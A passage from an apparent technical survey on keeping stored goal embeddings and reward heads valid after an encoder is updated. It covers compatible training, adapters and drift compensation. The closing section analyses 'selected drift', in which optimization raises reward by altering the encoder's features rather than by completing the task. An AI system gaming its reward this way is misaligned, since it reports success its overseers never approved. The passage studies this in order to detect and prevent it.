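BCT also worked when the new network was deeper or had twice as many features. In the second case, the old classifier read only the first 128 of the 256 new features. BCT failed when the researchers put a ReLU unit at the encoder's output. Verification fell to 34.70% because the old embeddings contained negative numbers, which the new encoder could no longer produce. BCT also failed when the old encoder was trained with an ordinary classification loss and the new one with a loss that depends only on the angle between vectors. A team that changes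 the form of its encoder's output will probably have trouble even with a compatibility loss.

If the old encoder is already nearly as good as the new one, there is little room for improvement. With an old encoder trained on 90% of the data, verification performance fell from 86.58% to 86.27%, which fails the empirical criterion even though the drop is only 0.31 percentage points.

#### Chains of updates

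Shen and colleagues also trained three encoders in turn, on 25%, 50% and 100% of the data. The second used the first one's classifier in its influence loss, and the third used the second one's.

| Gallery encoded by | Queries from version 1 | Queries from version 2 | Queries from version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 22.57% | 39.00% | 36.10% |
| Version 2 | not tested | 56.07% | 66.09% |

Version 3 remained compatible with version 1 even though its training never used version 1's classifier. But it did worse on the oldest gallery than version 2 had, despite being the better encoder. This could be the same gradual drift that occurs when a regularizer always uses the previous checkpoint as its reference, although three versions are too few to tell how a longer chain would behave. Using version 1's classifier in every influence loss would be safer for an objective that has to last through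 many updates.

A fixed gallery also limits how much later encoders can improve retrieval. In a similar sequence of upgrades, Su and colleagues found that BCT alone raised retrieval accuracy from 21.63% to 22.23% and then to 23.19%. When they also used a small network after each upgrade to move the stored embeddings toward the new encoder's features, without access to the raw images, accuracy reached 25.53% after the second upgrade.

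### Why distance matching failed in one study and worked in another

Shen and colleagues tried the most obvious way to make two encoders compatible, the squared-distance penalty from feature anchoring. They applied it to the old encoder's training images, and it failed almost completely, scoring 3.10% in verification. They suggest that the penalty is too local and restrictive.

*MixBCT* (2023) came to a different result with a similar penalty. In its hardest test, the old and new encoders learned from different people, and the old encoder was poor. With a weight of 10, distance matching reached 80.9% in verification against old embeddings, compared with 63.6% for the old encoder and 62.6% for BCT. In a further test, the researchers left out the 10% of old features furthest from their class averages and varied the weight:

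| Weight λ | New encoder against old embeddings | New encoder against itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.1% | 95.5% |
| 5 | 75.8% | 94.4% |
| 10 | 80.9% | 93.6% |
| 15 | 81.3% | 93.0% |
| 20 | 80.9% | 92.1% |

With a weight of 1, distance matching fails the empirical criterion here too, since its 58.1% is below the old encoder's 63.6%. Shen and colleagues give a result for only one setting, so their weight may have been too small. Su and colleagues, who used a penalty based on cosine similarity, found that the penalty's weight was decisive, which earlier work had overlooked. As they increased the weight, compatibility with the old gallery rose and then fell.

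The weight probably isn't the whole explanation, because even the smallest weight in the table gave 58.1%, not 3.10%. *MixBCT* applies its penalty to all the images the new encoder trains on, whereas Shen's team applied theirs only to the old half. *MixBCT*'s formula also uses the plain distance, whereas theirs uses the squared distance. The pull of a squared distance weakens as the features approach their target, so at a gap of 0.1 it is a tenth as strong as at a gap of 1. A plain distance pulls equally hard at both, which makes it harder for the classification loss to hold the features slightly off target.

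The table also shows that distance matching lowers performance. An unconstrained encoder trained on the same images reaches 95.3% against itself, 1.7 points higher than the result with a weight of 10. Distance matching requires the new encoder to copy the position of every old feature vector, including the badly placed ones.

*MixBCT*'s own method avoids most of this drawback. In each training batch, it replaces 30% of the new features with old features and trains one new classifier on the mixture. The old features are fixed, so the classifier's boundaries must fit around them, and the new features only need to fall on the correct side. The new encoder reached 83.1% when its embeddings were compared with old ones and 95.3% when they were compared with each other. If a person's old features are tightly grouped, the boundaries leave more room for the new features.

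The choice of method matters most when the old encoder is poor. BCT uses only one vector per person, which describes widely scattered embeddings badly. When the old encoder was good, BCT, distance matching and mixing all scored between 93.2% and 94.1% on verification.

*MixBCT* assumes the engineers have discarded the old classifier, so nothing in its training keeps an old classifier accurate. It would suit a team with stored goal vectors better than one with a stored reward head.

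### Preparing for an encoder that doesn't exist yet

A new encoder can be compatible with stored embeddings only in the information the old encoder captured. If the old encoder did not encode a cup's tilt, training a new one cannot add the tilt to the stored vectors.

Ramanujan, Vasu and colleagues (2021), in *Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems*, deal with this in advance. When they add an image to the gallery, they store its embedding and also a second vector, the *side information*, from another network. They usually train this second network with SimCLR, a method that uses no labels and teaches a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. Such features describe the image in general and don't depend on one task. When a new encoder arrives, the researchers train a small network h to predict its features from the two stored vectors:

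h(φ_old(x), ψ(x)) ≈ φ_new(x)

where ψ(x) is the side information. They then pass the whole gallery through h. The new encoder trains without any constraint, so it gives up no accuracy.

In the main test, the old encoder was trained on 500 classes of ImageNet photographs and the new one on all 1,000. A search counted as correct if the closest gallery item belonged to the same class as the query. Searches with the new encoder's queries were correct 65.0% of the time on the transformed gallery, compared with 46.9% for BCT and 68.1% after full backfilling. Without side information, the method still reached 61.8%, so most of the improvement over BCT came from h itself.

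Side information mattered more over two successive updates, after which the success rate was 57.4% with it and 44.9% without it. Each transformation loses some of the old content, and side information can replace part of what is lost. But when Seo and colleagues ran the method on photographs of pedestrians, side information didn't improve the results, probably because the network that supplied it had learned from general images.

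Forward-compatible training requires a second vector for every item and a pass over the whole gallery at each update. That pass takes much less compute than re-encoding the images. Ramanujan and colleagues note that any downstream model with its own trained weights must also be updated, because everything is in the new feature space after the update. A reward head is such a model. Forward-compatible training can map a goal vector into the new space, but h can't translate a head's weights, because they aren't the embedding of any image.

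### Extra dimensions

BCT lowers the new encoder's accuracy because the same features have to work for both the old classifier and the new one. OCA, the method Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Backward-Compatible Aligned Representations via an Orthogonal Transformation Layer*, partly separates these two roles by adding 32 features to the original 128. It trains the first 128 to work with each class's average old features, using the influence loss and a second loss on the angle between each new feature vector and its class average. The other 32 can hold new information.

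During training, all 160 features reach the new classifier through an *orthogonal layer*, which can rotate them but can't change lengths or angles. The researchers write the layer's matrix as Q = e^A, where Aᵀ = −A. Any such Q is a rotation, so they can adjust the entries of A freely within that constraint. They discard the layer after training. To compare a new query with an old gallery item, they fill the item's missing 32 features with zeros.

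On the ImageNet test, OCA's new encoder slightly outperformed an independent one (69.7% against 69.1%), so compatibility didn't reduce its performance. The orthogonal layer may not explain much of this result. A linear classifier can absorb a rotation into its own weights, so the layer doesn't let the network represent anything new and can only affect how training proceeds. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images, removing the layer lowered the success rate against the old gallery from 41.4% to 40.1% and against a new gallery from 62.0% to 61.2%. Adding one extra feature worked about as well as adding 32.

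### Strict and relaxed rotations

In *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) train the new encoder independently, then keep both encoders fixed while they fit a map B from the new feature space to the old one. B is an adapter, but the work belongs with compatible training because they aim to protect the new encoder.

If B is a strict rotation, all distances between the new features stay the same, and the new encoder keeps its full accuracy. However, a rotation can do little to fit the new features to the old space. In the ImageNet test where the old encoder learned 500 classes and the new one learned 1,000, new queries against the old gallery succeeded 43.9% of the time, barely above the old encoder's 43.6%. The fit was better when both encoders had learned all 1,000 classes and the new one was a much stronger network, with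 the success rate rising from 55.6% to 65.5%.

The relaxed version allows some stretching. If W is the matrix in B, then WWᵀ equals the identity matrix I for a rotation, and ‖WWᵀ − I‖ measures how far W is from one. The regularizer is

σ(α(‖WWᵀ − I‖ − λ)) · ‖WWᵀ − I‖

where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and α sets how abruptly it does so. The penalty is close to zero while the map stays within λ of a rotation and applies in full beyond that. (Unlike the λ in the other losses, this one is a tolerance and not a weight.)

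With λ = 12, the researchers adapted the stronger network to bird photographs. Queries from the new encoder succeeded 60.6% of the time against the old gallery, compared with 44.8% for the old encoder. Against a gallery from the new encoder, the map raised the success rate from 71.8% to 75.4% because it had learned from labelled bird photographs.

A tolerance of 12 is loose. With 1,024 features, it allows the map to stretch every direction by about 17%, or to stretch one direction 3.6-fold and leave the rest unchanged. In the earlier example of the cup on its mark, stretching the tilt axis more than twofold made a misplaced cup look closer to the goal than a tilted one.

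Strict rotations aren't ideal for a stored reward head either. They preserve the new encoder's distances, but the head needs inputs that are as close as possible to the old features. If a team lets the policy use the new features directly and passes a separately mapped copy to the head, it has no reason to restrict the map to rotations.

Three of these studies split ImageNet the same way, so their results can be compared to show each method's tradeoffs. The table shows how often the closest gallery item belonged to the correct class.

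| Method | Old encoder alone | New queries, stored gallery | New queries, new gallery | Independent new encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT, as run by Ramanujan and colleagues | 46.5% | 46.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% |
| Forward-compatible training | 46.5% | 65.0%, after transforming the gallery | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| BCT, as run by Ricci and colleagues in 2024 | 43.5% | 48.6% | 67.6% | 69.1% |
| OCA | 43.5% | 50.7% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
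| Strict rotation | 43.6% | 43.9% | 61.6% | 61.6% |

BCT lowered accuracy by 5.7 points in one study and 1.5 in another, although both used the same type of network with 128 features. How much a compatibility loss reduces accuracy therefore depends heavily on the training details, and a team would have to measure the reduction on its own encoder.

### Backfilling while the system runs

All the methods so far try to avoid backfilling. Seo and colleagues argue that it is still necessary for the best accuracy, and they propose a way to search the gallery while it is under way. During backfilling, part of the gallery has new embeddings and the rest has old ones. Their system searches each part separately with the matching encoder, then merges the results by distance. The encoders don't have to be compatible, because the system never compares a new embedding with an old one.

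This simple version has two drawbacks. Every query has to go through both encoders, and distances in the two feature spaces may be on different scales. If typical distances are around 1 in the old space and around 10 in the new one, almost every old item will rank above the new ones in the merged list.

To avoid the second encoding, the researchers train a small network that converts a query's new features into old ones. This is easier than converting old features into new ones, as forward-compatible training does, because the new features usually contain more information. To make distances in the two spaces comparable, they train with a loss that requires the distance between two images of the same class in either space to be smaller than the distances between images of different classes in both.

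Each method's score is its average accuracy over the whole course of backfilling, scaled so that 0% matches the old gallery and 100% matches a fully backfilled one. On ImageNet, simple merging scored 44% and the full method 110%, compared with 4% for BCT and 62% for forward-compatible training with side information. The full method can exceed 100% because it also trains an extra layer on top of the new encoder. On the other three datasets it scored between 55% and 170%. It loses no accuracy once backfilling is complete, but it needs the raw images.

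The order of backfilling also matters. Seo and colleagues begin with the images for which the old classifier's confidence was lowest. Ricci and colleagues begin with the embeddings furthest from their class average, and they matched the new encoder's full accuracy after backfilling less than half of the gallery.

### From galleries to rewards

A stored goal embedding corresponds to a gallery item, and the robot's current camera image to the query. The reward depends on the distance between the image's embedding and the goal embedding, which came from an older encoder. A reward head corresponds to the old classifier, because its frozen weights have to work with the new encoder's features.

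For a goal with a cut-off distance ε, the strict criterion guarantees that every correct decision stays correct after an update. Let the two classes be images that satisfy the goal and images that don't. If an upright cup was within ε of the stored goal before the update, its new distance is no larger, so it still counts as a success. If a fallen cup was further away than ε, its new distance is no smaller, so it still counts as a failure.

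The guarantee doesn't cover whether distance to the goal still falls as the arm makes progress. Suppose the old encoder put a half-raised cup at distance 2 from the goal and a fallen one at distance 3. Neither cup is upright, so the criterion only requires that these distances not shrink. A new encoder that puts the half-raised cup at 5 and leaves the fallen one at 3 meets the criterion, but the arm now loses reward when it starts to lift the cup. If a reward has to guide the agent step by step, a team should also check that the new encoder preserves the order of intermediate states.

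The empirical criterion is even weaker. It averages over many searches, so a new encoder can meet it even if a robot's only goal is among the negative flips. It also requires scores to improve, but a team that wants to keep an objective fixed needs them to stay the same.

#### A compatibility loss for a reward head

The team can replace the old classifier in BCT with its reward head. With w and c frozen, it would train the new encoder on

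new-task loss + λ × average of (w·φ_new(x) + c − r(x))²

over its labelled anchor images, where r(x) is the correct reward. This resembles the score penalty for a single head, but the new encoder can start from random weights and have another architecture. If it has more features than the head expects, the head can read a reserved block of them, as in OCA.

The squared error is important here because the classification loss in BCT only requires the correct class to score much higher than the others. If an old classifier gave an upright cup 2 for "upright" and 0 for "fallen", the loss is 0.13. A new encoder that changes these scores to 6 and −3 lowers the loss to about 0.0001, so training favors the change. A reward that triples in size could outweigh every other term in the agent's objective.

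One head would probably restrict the new encoder less than BCT does. In the main face experiment, the old classifier had roughly 29,500 weight vectors in a 128-dimensional feature space, so it constrained the new encoder in almost every direction.

To use OCA with stored goals, the team should drop the 32 extra features before computing the reward. In a search, these features don't affect the ranking, because many gallery items are compared with one query and its extra features scale every cosine similarity by the same factor. An agent compares many states with one goal, and the extra features differ from state to state. A state whose first 128 features match the goal perfectly has a similarity of 1 if its extra features are zero, but only 0.71 if their norm equals that of the first 128.

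The ImageNet figures measure only whether the right item comes first for each query. The face verification test applies one cut-off to all pairs, which is closer to how a robot decides that it has finished. On that test, BCT achieved only 30% of the possible gain.

#### When it would be worth the trouble

Retrieval engineers avoid backfilling because they have millions of images to re-encode. A robot team may have only twenty goal photographs, which it can re-encode in a second, and refitting a head on a few thousand labelled images takes little longer. Compatible training makes more sense if the goal photographs are gone or never existed, or if hundreds of robots in the field hold heads and goal vectors that the team can't easily replace. It could also help when re-encoding would change the order of states around a goal, because the compatibility loss can preserve the old order on the anchors.

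During a gradual changeover between encoders, a team could use the idea behind online backfilling and compare each goal only with features from the encoder version that produced it. If an agent chooses between goals by distance, the distances from different versions would then need to be on comparable scales, as they do when search results are merged.

The retrieval studies provide no direct evidence for any of this. They all measure how well images match other images, and none trains a reward head or has an agent act on the result. Tests on agents may exist outside this literature. A suitable test would train a new encoder with the head frozen, let an agent maximize the head's output, and compare that agent's true success rate with that of an agent using a refitted head.

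Such a test has to include the agent, because optimization can lead the agent to the encoder's errors. In retrieval, engineers can score a search system against labels because queries arrive regardless of the encoder's mistakes. If a new encoder gives a high score to one fallen pose in a thousand, a labelled test records an error rate of 0.1%. But an arm that tries many poses and repeats whatever earns the most reward may find that pose and keep returning to it.

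## Mapping between old and new features after an update

A compatibility loss helps only while the new encoder is still training. If the encoder has already changed, or came from another company, the team has to repair its stored objectives afterward. The team can re-encode the stored goals, refit the reward head on labels, or fit an adapter, which is a small map between the two feature spaces.

| Repair | Data it needs | Result |
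|---|---|---|
| Re-encode the goals | The raw goal images | Goals match the new features, but distances around them may change |
| Refit the head | Images with correct rewards | A new head that agrees with the labels |
| Fit an adapter | Images passed through both encoders, without labels | An approximation of the features on the other side |

An adapter can map old features to new ones or new features to old ones. An old-to-new adapter translates each stored goal vector once, which helps if the goal photograph is no longer available to re-encode. Distances are then measured in the new encoder's feature space, as they are after re-encoding.

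An adapter that maps new features to old ones has to run on every camera image, but the team can keep its existing heads, goals and cut-offs. An accurate adapter also restores the old distances, so it reverses a stretch like the one that made the misplaced cup look closer to the goal than the tilted one.

For a linear reward head, a linear adapter adds no running cost. If the adapter is g(y) = My + t, the old head computes

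w·(My + t) + c = (Mᵀw)·y + w·t + c

The team can therefore store Mᵀw and w·t + c as a new head and discard the adapter.

### Three kinds of adapter

Search engineers fit adapters so that queries from a new encoder can search a gallery of old embeddings. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) compares three kinds of adapter. Let aⱼ be the old features of item j and bⱼ its new features. Fitting an adapter g means minimizing the average of ‖g(bⱼ) − aⱼ‖².

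| Adapter | Formula | Numbers stored for 768 features | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal Procrustes | g(y) = Ry, where R is a rotation or reflection | 590,000 | Can't undo stretching, or a shift unless the team first subtracts the averages |
| Low-rank affine | g(y) = PQᵀy + t, where P and Q have r columns | 99,000 for r = 64 | Keeps only r directions |
| Small residual network | g(y) = y + W₂σ(W₁y + u₁) + u₂ | 394,000 with 256 hidden units | Has to keep running, because it is nonlinear |

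In the third formula, σ is a smooth nonlinear function, and the network adds a correction to the features it receives.

The Procrustes adapter is the same best-fitting rotation that a team can use to measure drift, and a short derivation shows where its formula comes from. Let A and B be the matrices with the vectors aⱼ and bⱼ as columns. Because R doesn't change lengths,

‖A − RB‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(RᵀABᵀ)

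where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The best R makes tr(RᵀABᵀ) as large as possible. Take the singular value decomposition ABᵀ = UΣVᵀ, in which U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace then equals tr(VᵀRᵀUΣ). The matrix VᵀRᵀU is also orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1, and the trace is largest when this matrix is the identity. That gives R = UVᵀ.

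#### A fit by hand

Suppose an update applies the quarter turn from before and also lengthens the upright cup's vector. That vector moves from (2, 0) to (0, −3), and the fallen cup's vector moves from (0, 1) to (1, 0). In the matrices below, a semicolon separates the rows.

The upright cup contributes [0 −6; 0 0] to ABᵀ and the fallen cup contributes [0 0; 1 0]. Their sum factors as

[0 −6; 1 0] = [1 0; 0 1] · [6 0; 0 1] · [0 −1; 1 0]

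These factors are U, Σ and Vᵀ. Dropping Σ leaves R = [0 −1; 1 0], which maps (x, y) to (−y, x).

The adapter maps the fallen cup back to (0, 1), but it maps the upright cup to (3, 0) instead of (2, 0) because a rotation can't undo the stretch. The old head, with weights (1, 0), ranks the cups correctly again but gives the upright cup a reward of 3 instead of 2. A full affine map could also shrink the first feature by a third, which would return both cups to their old features.

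A low-rank map with r = 1 and no offset would send the upright cup to (2, 0) and the fallen one to (0, 0). A head that depended only on the second feature would give both cups the same score.

#### How many pairs each adapter needs

If the new features were an exact rotation of the old ones, 768 independent pairs would determine a Procrustes map between spaces of 768 features. A full affine map would need 769. Real updates never fit such maps exactly, so engineers use many more pairs. Vejendla used 20,000 for all three adapters, about 2% of the items in the database. For the residual network, 5,000 pairs were enough to recover over 97% of the new model's results, and 16,000 recovered about 99.1%. Vejendla does not report how recovery varies with the number of pairs for the other two adapters.

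### The results of Drift-Adapter

The main tests used databases of a million items. The text tests replaced the model MiniLM with the larger MPNet, and the image test replaced a small version of CLIP with a larger one. For each query, the new model's ten nearest items counted as the correct results. The table shows how many of these a search of the old database found, relative to full re-encoding.

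| Items | No adapter | Procrustes | Low-rank affine | Residual network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 65.2% | 97.4% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 58.9% | 96.8% | 97.9% | 99.0% |
| Emotional messages | 72.3% | 95.3% | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| Images | 63.5% | 94.2% | 96.1% | 97.8% |

From these figures, Vejendla concludes that adapters recover 95–99% of the recall of full re-encoding. The adapters add less than 10 microseconds to a query and take about a minute or less to fit. When the old model was a much simpler model that averages word vectors, the best adapter recovered only 71.5% of that recall.

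The claimed saving is hard to verify because Vejendla estimates that re-encoding a million items takes about 100 GPU-hours in one comparison and 0.5–1 GPU-hours in another. The saving is over a hundredfold using the first figure, but there is hardly any using the second.

#### Why the no-adapter scores look wrong

MiniLM outputs 384 numbers and MPNet 768, so a search can't compare their features directly. Vejendla explains how to equalize the sizes for the word-vector test, but not for the other tests. Even with equal sizes, two separately trained models have unrelated axes, so searching one model's features with a query from the other should find almost none of the correct items. Picking ten items at random from a million would find 0.001% of them on average. When Shen and colleagues compared features from separately trained face encoders, accuracy was 0%.

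A score of about 65% therefore needs an explanation. The baseline may have used the old model for the queries as well, in which case the score would measure how often the old and new models agree on an item's nearest neighbours.

The adapter scores also look too high. A perfect adapter reproduces the old model's query features, so it returns the old model's ten nearest items. It can score 99% only if the two models agree on 99% of those items. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) measured agreement for ten other pairs of text models. Between 11% and 29% of the new model's ten nearest passages were missing even from the old model's nearest 50, so a perfect adapter could have scored at most 71–89%. An imperfect adapter might do slightly better by keeping some information from the new model's query features, but it would still be searching the old embeddings.

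MiniLM and MPNet may agree more than those pairs do. The databases may also have made the task easier. The standard AG-News training set has only 120,000 articles, so a million items drawn from it must include many repeats. Until someone reproduces the results, the 95–99% figure is weak evidence that an adapter will work elsewhere.

### Comparing an adapter with the old model

Engineers could keep the old model instead of installing an adapter, so Zhao and colleagues tested whether searches with an adapter beat searches with the old model alone. On 15 pairs of models, they tried five types of adapter: Procrustes, a full affine map, low-rank maps with 64 and 128 directions, and a residual network. For five of the pairs, the table shows the share of relevant passages or code functions that appeared in the first ten results.

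| Old model → new model | Old model | New model | Best adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM → bge-base | 83.4% | 88.1% | 56.2% |
| bge-small → bge-base | 86.5% | 88.1% | 68.5% |
| bge-base → e5-base | 88.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| CodeSage small → base | 98.9% | 99.0% | 97.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding 0.6B → 8B | 86.5% | 90.7% | 86.9% |

Adapters beat the old model only in the last pair, and by at most 0.44 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues had decided in advance to ignore differences below 0.5 points.

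On the first pair, the Procrustes adapter in the main test found 41.2% of the relevant passages, which is 46.8% of the new model's recall. It would have needed 94.7% of the new model's recall to match the old model. On the CodeSage pair, the same kind of adapter reached 98% of the new model's recall but was still worse than no update, because the old model already reached 99.9%.

Low-rank maps with 64 directions did worst on 14 of the 15 pairs, although they beat Procrustes in every test in *Drift-Adapter*. On the first pair, they reached 25% of the new model's recall, while a full affine map reached 64%. Discarding directions evidently reduced recall a lot for these models.

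Measures of average similarity only partly predicted the adapter's recall. Across the ten main text pairs, linear CKA and the Procrustes residual each had a correlation with recall of about 0.75 in absolute value. When Zhao and colleagues added the code pairs, the correlation for CKA fell to −0.19.

#### What counts as a correct result

The two studies define a correct result differently. Vejendla counts a result as correct if it is among the new model's ten nearest items, so the new model is right by definition. Zhao and colleagues instead use relevance labels from outside the models. In their main text collection, human judges had marked about one relevant passage per query.

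Suppose an adapter finds nine of the new model's ten nearest passages but misses the one that answers the question. It scores 90% under the first definition and 0% under the second. An adapter that finds only the useful passage scores 10% under the first and 100% under the second. The first score also doesn't show whether the update was worth making, because the old model might have found the useful passage too.

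A stored objective needs a third definition, in which the correct score is the one the team approved. The old encoder and head reproduce that score exactly, so an adapter can at best match a frozen copy of the old encoder. An adapter is useful when a second encoder is too slow to run, or when the team can use the old encoder to collect pairs of old and new features but can't put it on the robot.

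#### An adapter that does beat the old model

A different way of fitting the adapter can improve search. Byun (2026), in *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility*, argues that copying old features also copies their errors. Byun's adapter, a small network, still learns to approximate the old features, but three further penalties preserve information from the new ones:

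- A second network has to reconstruct the new features from the adapter's output.
- Distances between pairs of items should stay as they were in the new space.
- Angles between triples of items should stay the same too.

Byun trained an adapter on about 558,000 image-text pairs and tested it on three model updates. When a model called UniME replaced CLIP, the old model ranked the right caption first for 69.8% of photographs. A small network fitted by squared error alone reached 63.4%, Byun's adapter reached 77.8%, and re-encoding the database with the new model gave 86.5%. Across the three updates and three groups of tests, Byun's adapter scored above the old model on all nine averages, while the squared-error network scored below it on six.

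These updates also gave adapters more room to improve. The old models reached 60–94% of the new models' scores, compared with 92–99% in the 12 genuine upgrades that Zhao and colleagues studied.

An adapter like Byun's is less suitable for preserving a reward because a stored goal and cut-off depend on the old model's distances, and the adapter keeps some of the new model's distances where the two conflict.

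### Re-encoding later instead of now

Some engineers use the old database only to suggest candidates. For each query, the old model picks the nearest 50 documents, and the new model encodes any it hasn't yet processed and reranks all 50. A background job encodes the rest. When bge-base replaced MiniLM in a collection of a million passages, this method came within 0.23 percentage points of the new model's recall. It had re-encoded 26.4% of the passages by the end of the test queries.

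Zhao and colleagues conclude that reusing an old database only delays re-encoding. They assume that the engineers want to retire the old embeddings, which requires a new embedding for every document. The methods differ in when they re-encode the documents and in how well the search performs in the meantime.

The early part of the cost is predictable. If each of m queries picked K documents at random from a collection of N, the expected share encoded would be

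1 − (1 − K/N)ᵐ

For K = 50, N = 1,000,000 and m = 6,980, the formula gives 29.5%. Real queries often pick the same documents, and the measured shares were 25–27%. Zhao and colleagues prove that the formula is an upper limit on the expected share when queries arrive independently. In the full collection of 8.8 million passages, the same number of candidates per query covered less than 4%.

A robotics team with many stored goal photographs could similarly re-encode each one when the robot next needs it. If the team instead keeps the old goal vectors permanently, every later encoder needs its own adapter. Fitting each adapter directly to the original features is safer than chaining adapters, because errors may accumulate along the chain, although Vejendla did not test chains.

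### Estimating drift without the old data

A team may have deleted the images it used to define its objective. *Semantic drift compensation*, which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2020, addresses a similar problem in image classifiers. The classifier stores an average feature vector for each class. After it learns new classes, the method uses the new images to estimate how the features have moved, and shifts the old averages accordingly.

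Goswami, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Query Drift Compensation*, applied this idea to text search, but moved the new queries back instead of moving the stored vectors forward. After training on a new task, they computed

Δ = average of (f_new(q) − f_old(q))

over that task's queries. For a search of an older collection, they subtracted Δ from the new query's features. After several updates, they subtracted the sum of the corresponding vectors.

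One experiment trained a single model on five collections in turn and measured search quality on a scale where 100 is perfect. The average was 49.4 with ordinary fine-tuning and old document embeddings. Subtracting the drift raised it to 53.5, and also penalizing feature movement during training raised it to 54.1, the same as training on all five collections together.

Re-encoding all the documents after ordinary fine-tuning gave only 50.1. Goswami and colleagues attribute this to the updated model having become worse at representing the old documents, and to the document embeddings having moved further than the query embeddings. Re-encoding a goal photograph could have the same problem if the new encoder has become worse at representing what the photograph shows.

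A single vector can correct a shift but not a rotation. Under the quarter turn, (2, 0) moves to (0, −2) and (−2, 0) moves to (0, 2). The average movement is zero, so the method would change nothing. Using 20 local drift vectors instead of one improved the search scores by at most 0.7 points, but the model updates in those tests were short fine-tuning runs that started from the previous model.

The method requires running the new queries through the old encoder. A team that has both encoders and new images could instead fit a full adapter. Either way, the team has to assume that the update changed the features of the lost images in the same way as those of the new images.

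### An agent that re-encodes its archive

Some agents store many feature vectors and routinely recompute them during training. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (Lillo and Cheney, 2026) describes such an agent, TeLAPA, built for a series of grid-world tasks. For each task, it keeps an archive of about 256 policies that solve the task in different ways. An encoder turns recorded episodes of each policy into a vector that describes its behaviour. When a new task begins, the agent uses distances between these vectors to choose a varied shortlist of old policies, then tries each one briefly.

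TeLAPA retrains its encoder after every task, which would make the old vectors incomparable with new ones. It therefore passes the stored episodes through the updated encoder and replaces every policy's vector with the new average, rescaled to a common range. While the encoder trains, TeLAPA also penalizes changes in the features of a set of anchor episodes.

Over 20 runs, TeLAPA's mean success rate was 0.706 (95% confidence interval about ±0.08), compared with 0.507 (about ±0.10) for a version with a fixed encoder and no re-encoding. This shows that updating the encoder and re-encoding the archive can work better than freezing the encoder. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of re-encoding, because a fixed encoder has no drift to correct. A direct test would update the encoder but leave the old vectors unchanged.

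The agent is also less exposed to errors than a robot with a stored goal, because distances only determine which policies it tries, and it chooses among them by the real rewards they earn. TeLAPA took 1.3 times as long to run as ordinary fine-tuning and needed up to 53 GB of memory.

### When an adapter is enough for a reward head

An adapter's average error, like average displacement, can be small even if the old head gives wrong scores to the states the agent is supposed to reach.

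Suppose the old encoder has a feature that measures how far a cup has been raised: 0 for a fallen cup, 1 for a half-raised one and 2 for an upright one. The new encoder gives 0, 1 and 1.2 for the same positions. The team fits a linear adapter by least squares on 900 images of fallen cups, 95 of half-raised cups and 5 of upright ones. The adapter accounts for 97% of the variation in the old feature, but it gives upright cups only 1.26. With a cut-off of 1.5 for success, none of the arm's attempts would count as successful.

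If the team weights the three kinds of image equally, upright cups get 1.68 and half-raised cups 1.39. The cut-off then works again, but the average error over the original 1,000 images is larger.

Search adapters have similar weaknesses. Vejendla found that many of the remaining failures on news articles involved rare names or articles that fell between two topics. In an artificial test where two groups of items drifted in different ways, a single adapter recovered 85% of the new model's results. Two specialized adapters recovered 94%, but the system had to know which group each query belonged to.

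Experiments with agents also suggest that a good general fit may not be enough. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, connected one agent's encoder to another agent's controller, the part that chooses actions. They fitted a linear map on matching observations and did no further training. In a driving game, agents combined from different training runs averaged 175 when connected directly and 822 with the map. In a spacecraft-landing game, the map helped, but the combined agents did much worse than agents trained as a whole. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that small errors in the features made the spacecraft veer off course and crash, but they didn't test this.

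A team should therefore fit and test its adapter on successes, near misses and the states on the way to the goal. It can then let the agent run under supervision, collect images of the states that receive the highest rewards, and score them with the old encoder. If the scores disagree, the team can add those images to the pairs and refit the adapter. The adapter is good enough when its errors on these states are too small to change which state scores higher or whether a state passes the cut-off.

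## When optimizing the objective changes the features

Training an encoder on new data or a new task can change its features for reasons unrelated to the objective. This *incidental drift* may raise or lower the reward. Features can also change because doing so raises the reward, even when the task is not done, as when a cup that should be set upright stays on its side. This *selected drift* is harder to correct because the training that causes it resumes after every repair.

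### A reward that rises while nothing moves

Suppose an encoder multiplies an agent's position s by a number a, so φ(s) = a·s. The goal is position g = 5, and the team re-encodes it with the current encoder, so the reward is

r = −|φ(s) − φ(g)| = −|a(s − g)|

When the agent is at position 3 and a = 1, its reward is −2, and moving to position 4 would raise it to −1. If training can also change a, shrinking it to 0.1 raises the reward to −0.2 while the agent stays at position 3. Gradient ascent would keep shrinking a until it reached 0, where every position earns the highest possible reward. Self-predictive training can collapse in the same way, but here the objective itself causes the collapse.

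The other stored forms fail differently. If the team stored the old goal vector, 5, training raises a to 5/3. Position 3 then has a feature value of 5 and gets the maximum reward of 0, while the real goal gets −3.33. If the team stored a linear head r = φ(s) instead, the reward grows without limit as a grows.

Selected drift can also do far more damage per step than random drift. Suppose an encoder has 1,000 features, the head's weights have length 1, and each training step moves an image's features by a distance δ. A step in a random direction typically changes the score by about δ/32, up or down, so after 10,000 such steps the score has typically changed by about 3δ. If every step instead points along the head's weights, the score changes by 10,000δ.

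A team that saved the old encoder can separate real progress from changes in the features. Suppose the agent moves to 3.5 while a falls to 0.1, so its reward rises from −2 to −0.15. Under the old encoder, the reward at the new position would be −1.5. The agent's movement accounts for 0.5 of the gain, and the change in the encoder accounts for the other 1.35.

### How training selects for drift

Optimizing an objective changes the features most directly when the objective's gradient reaches the encoder. The optimizer can then raise the reward either by reaching better states or by adjusting the encoder's weights so that the same states score higher.

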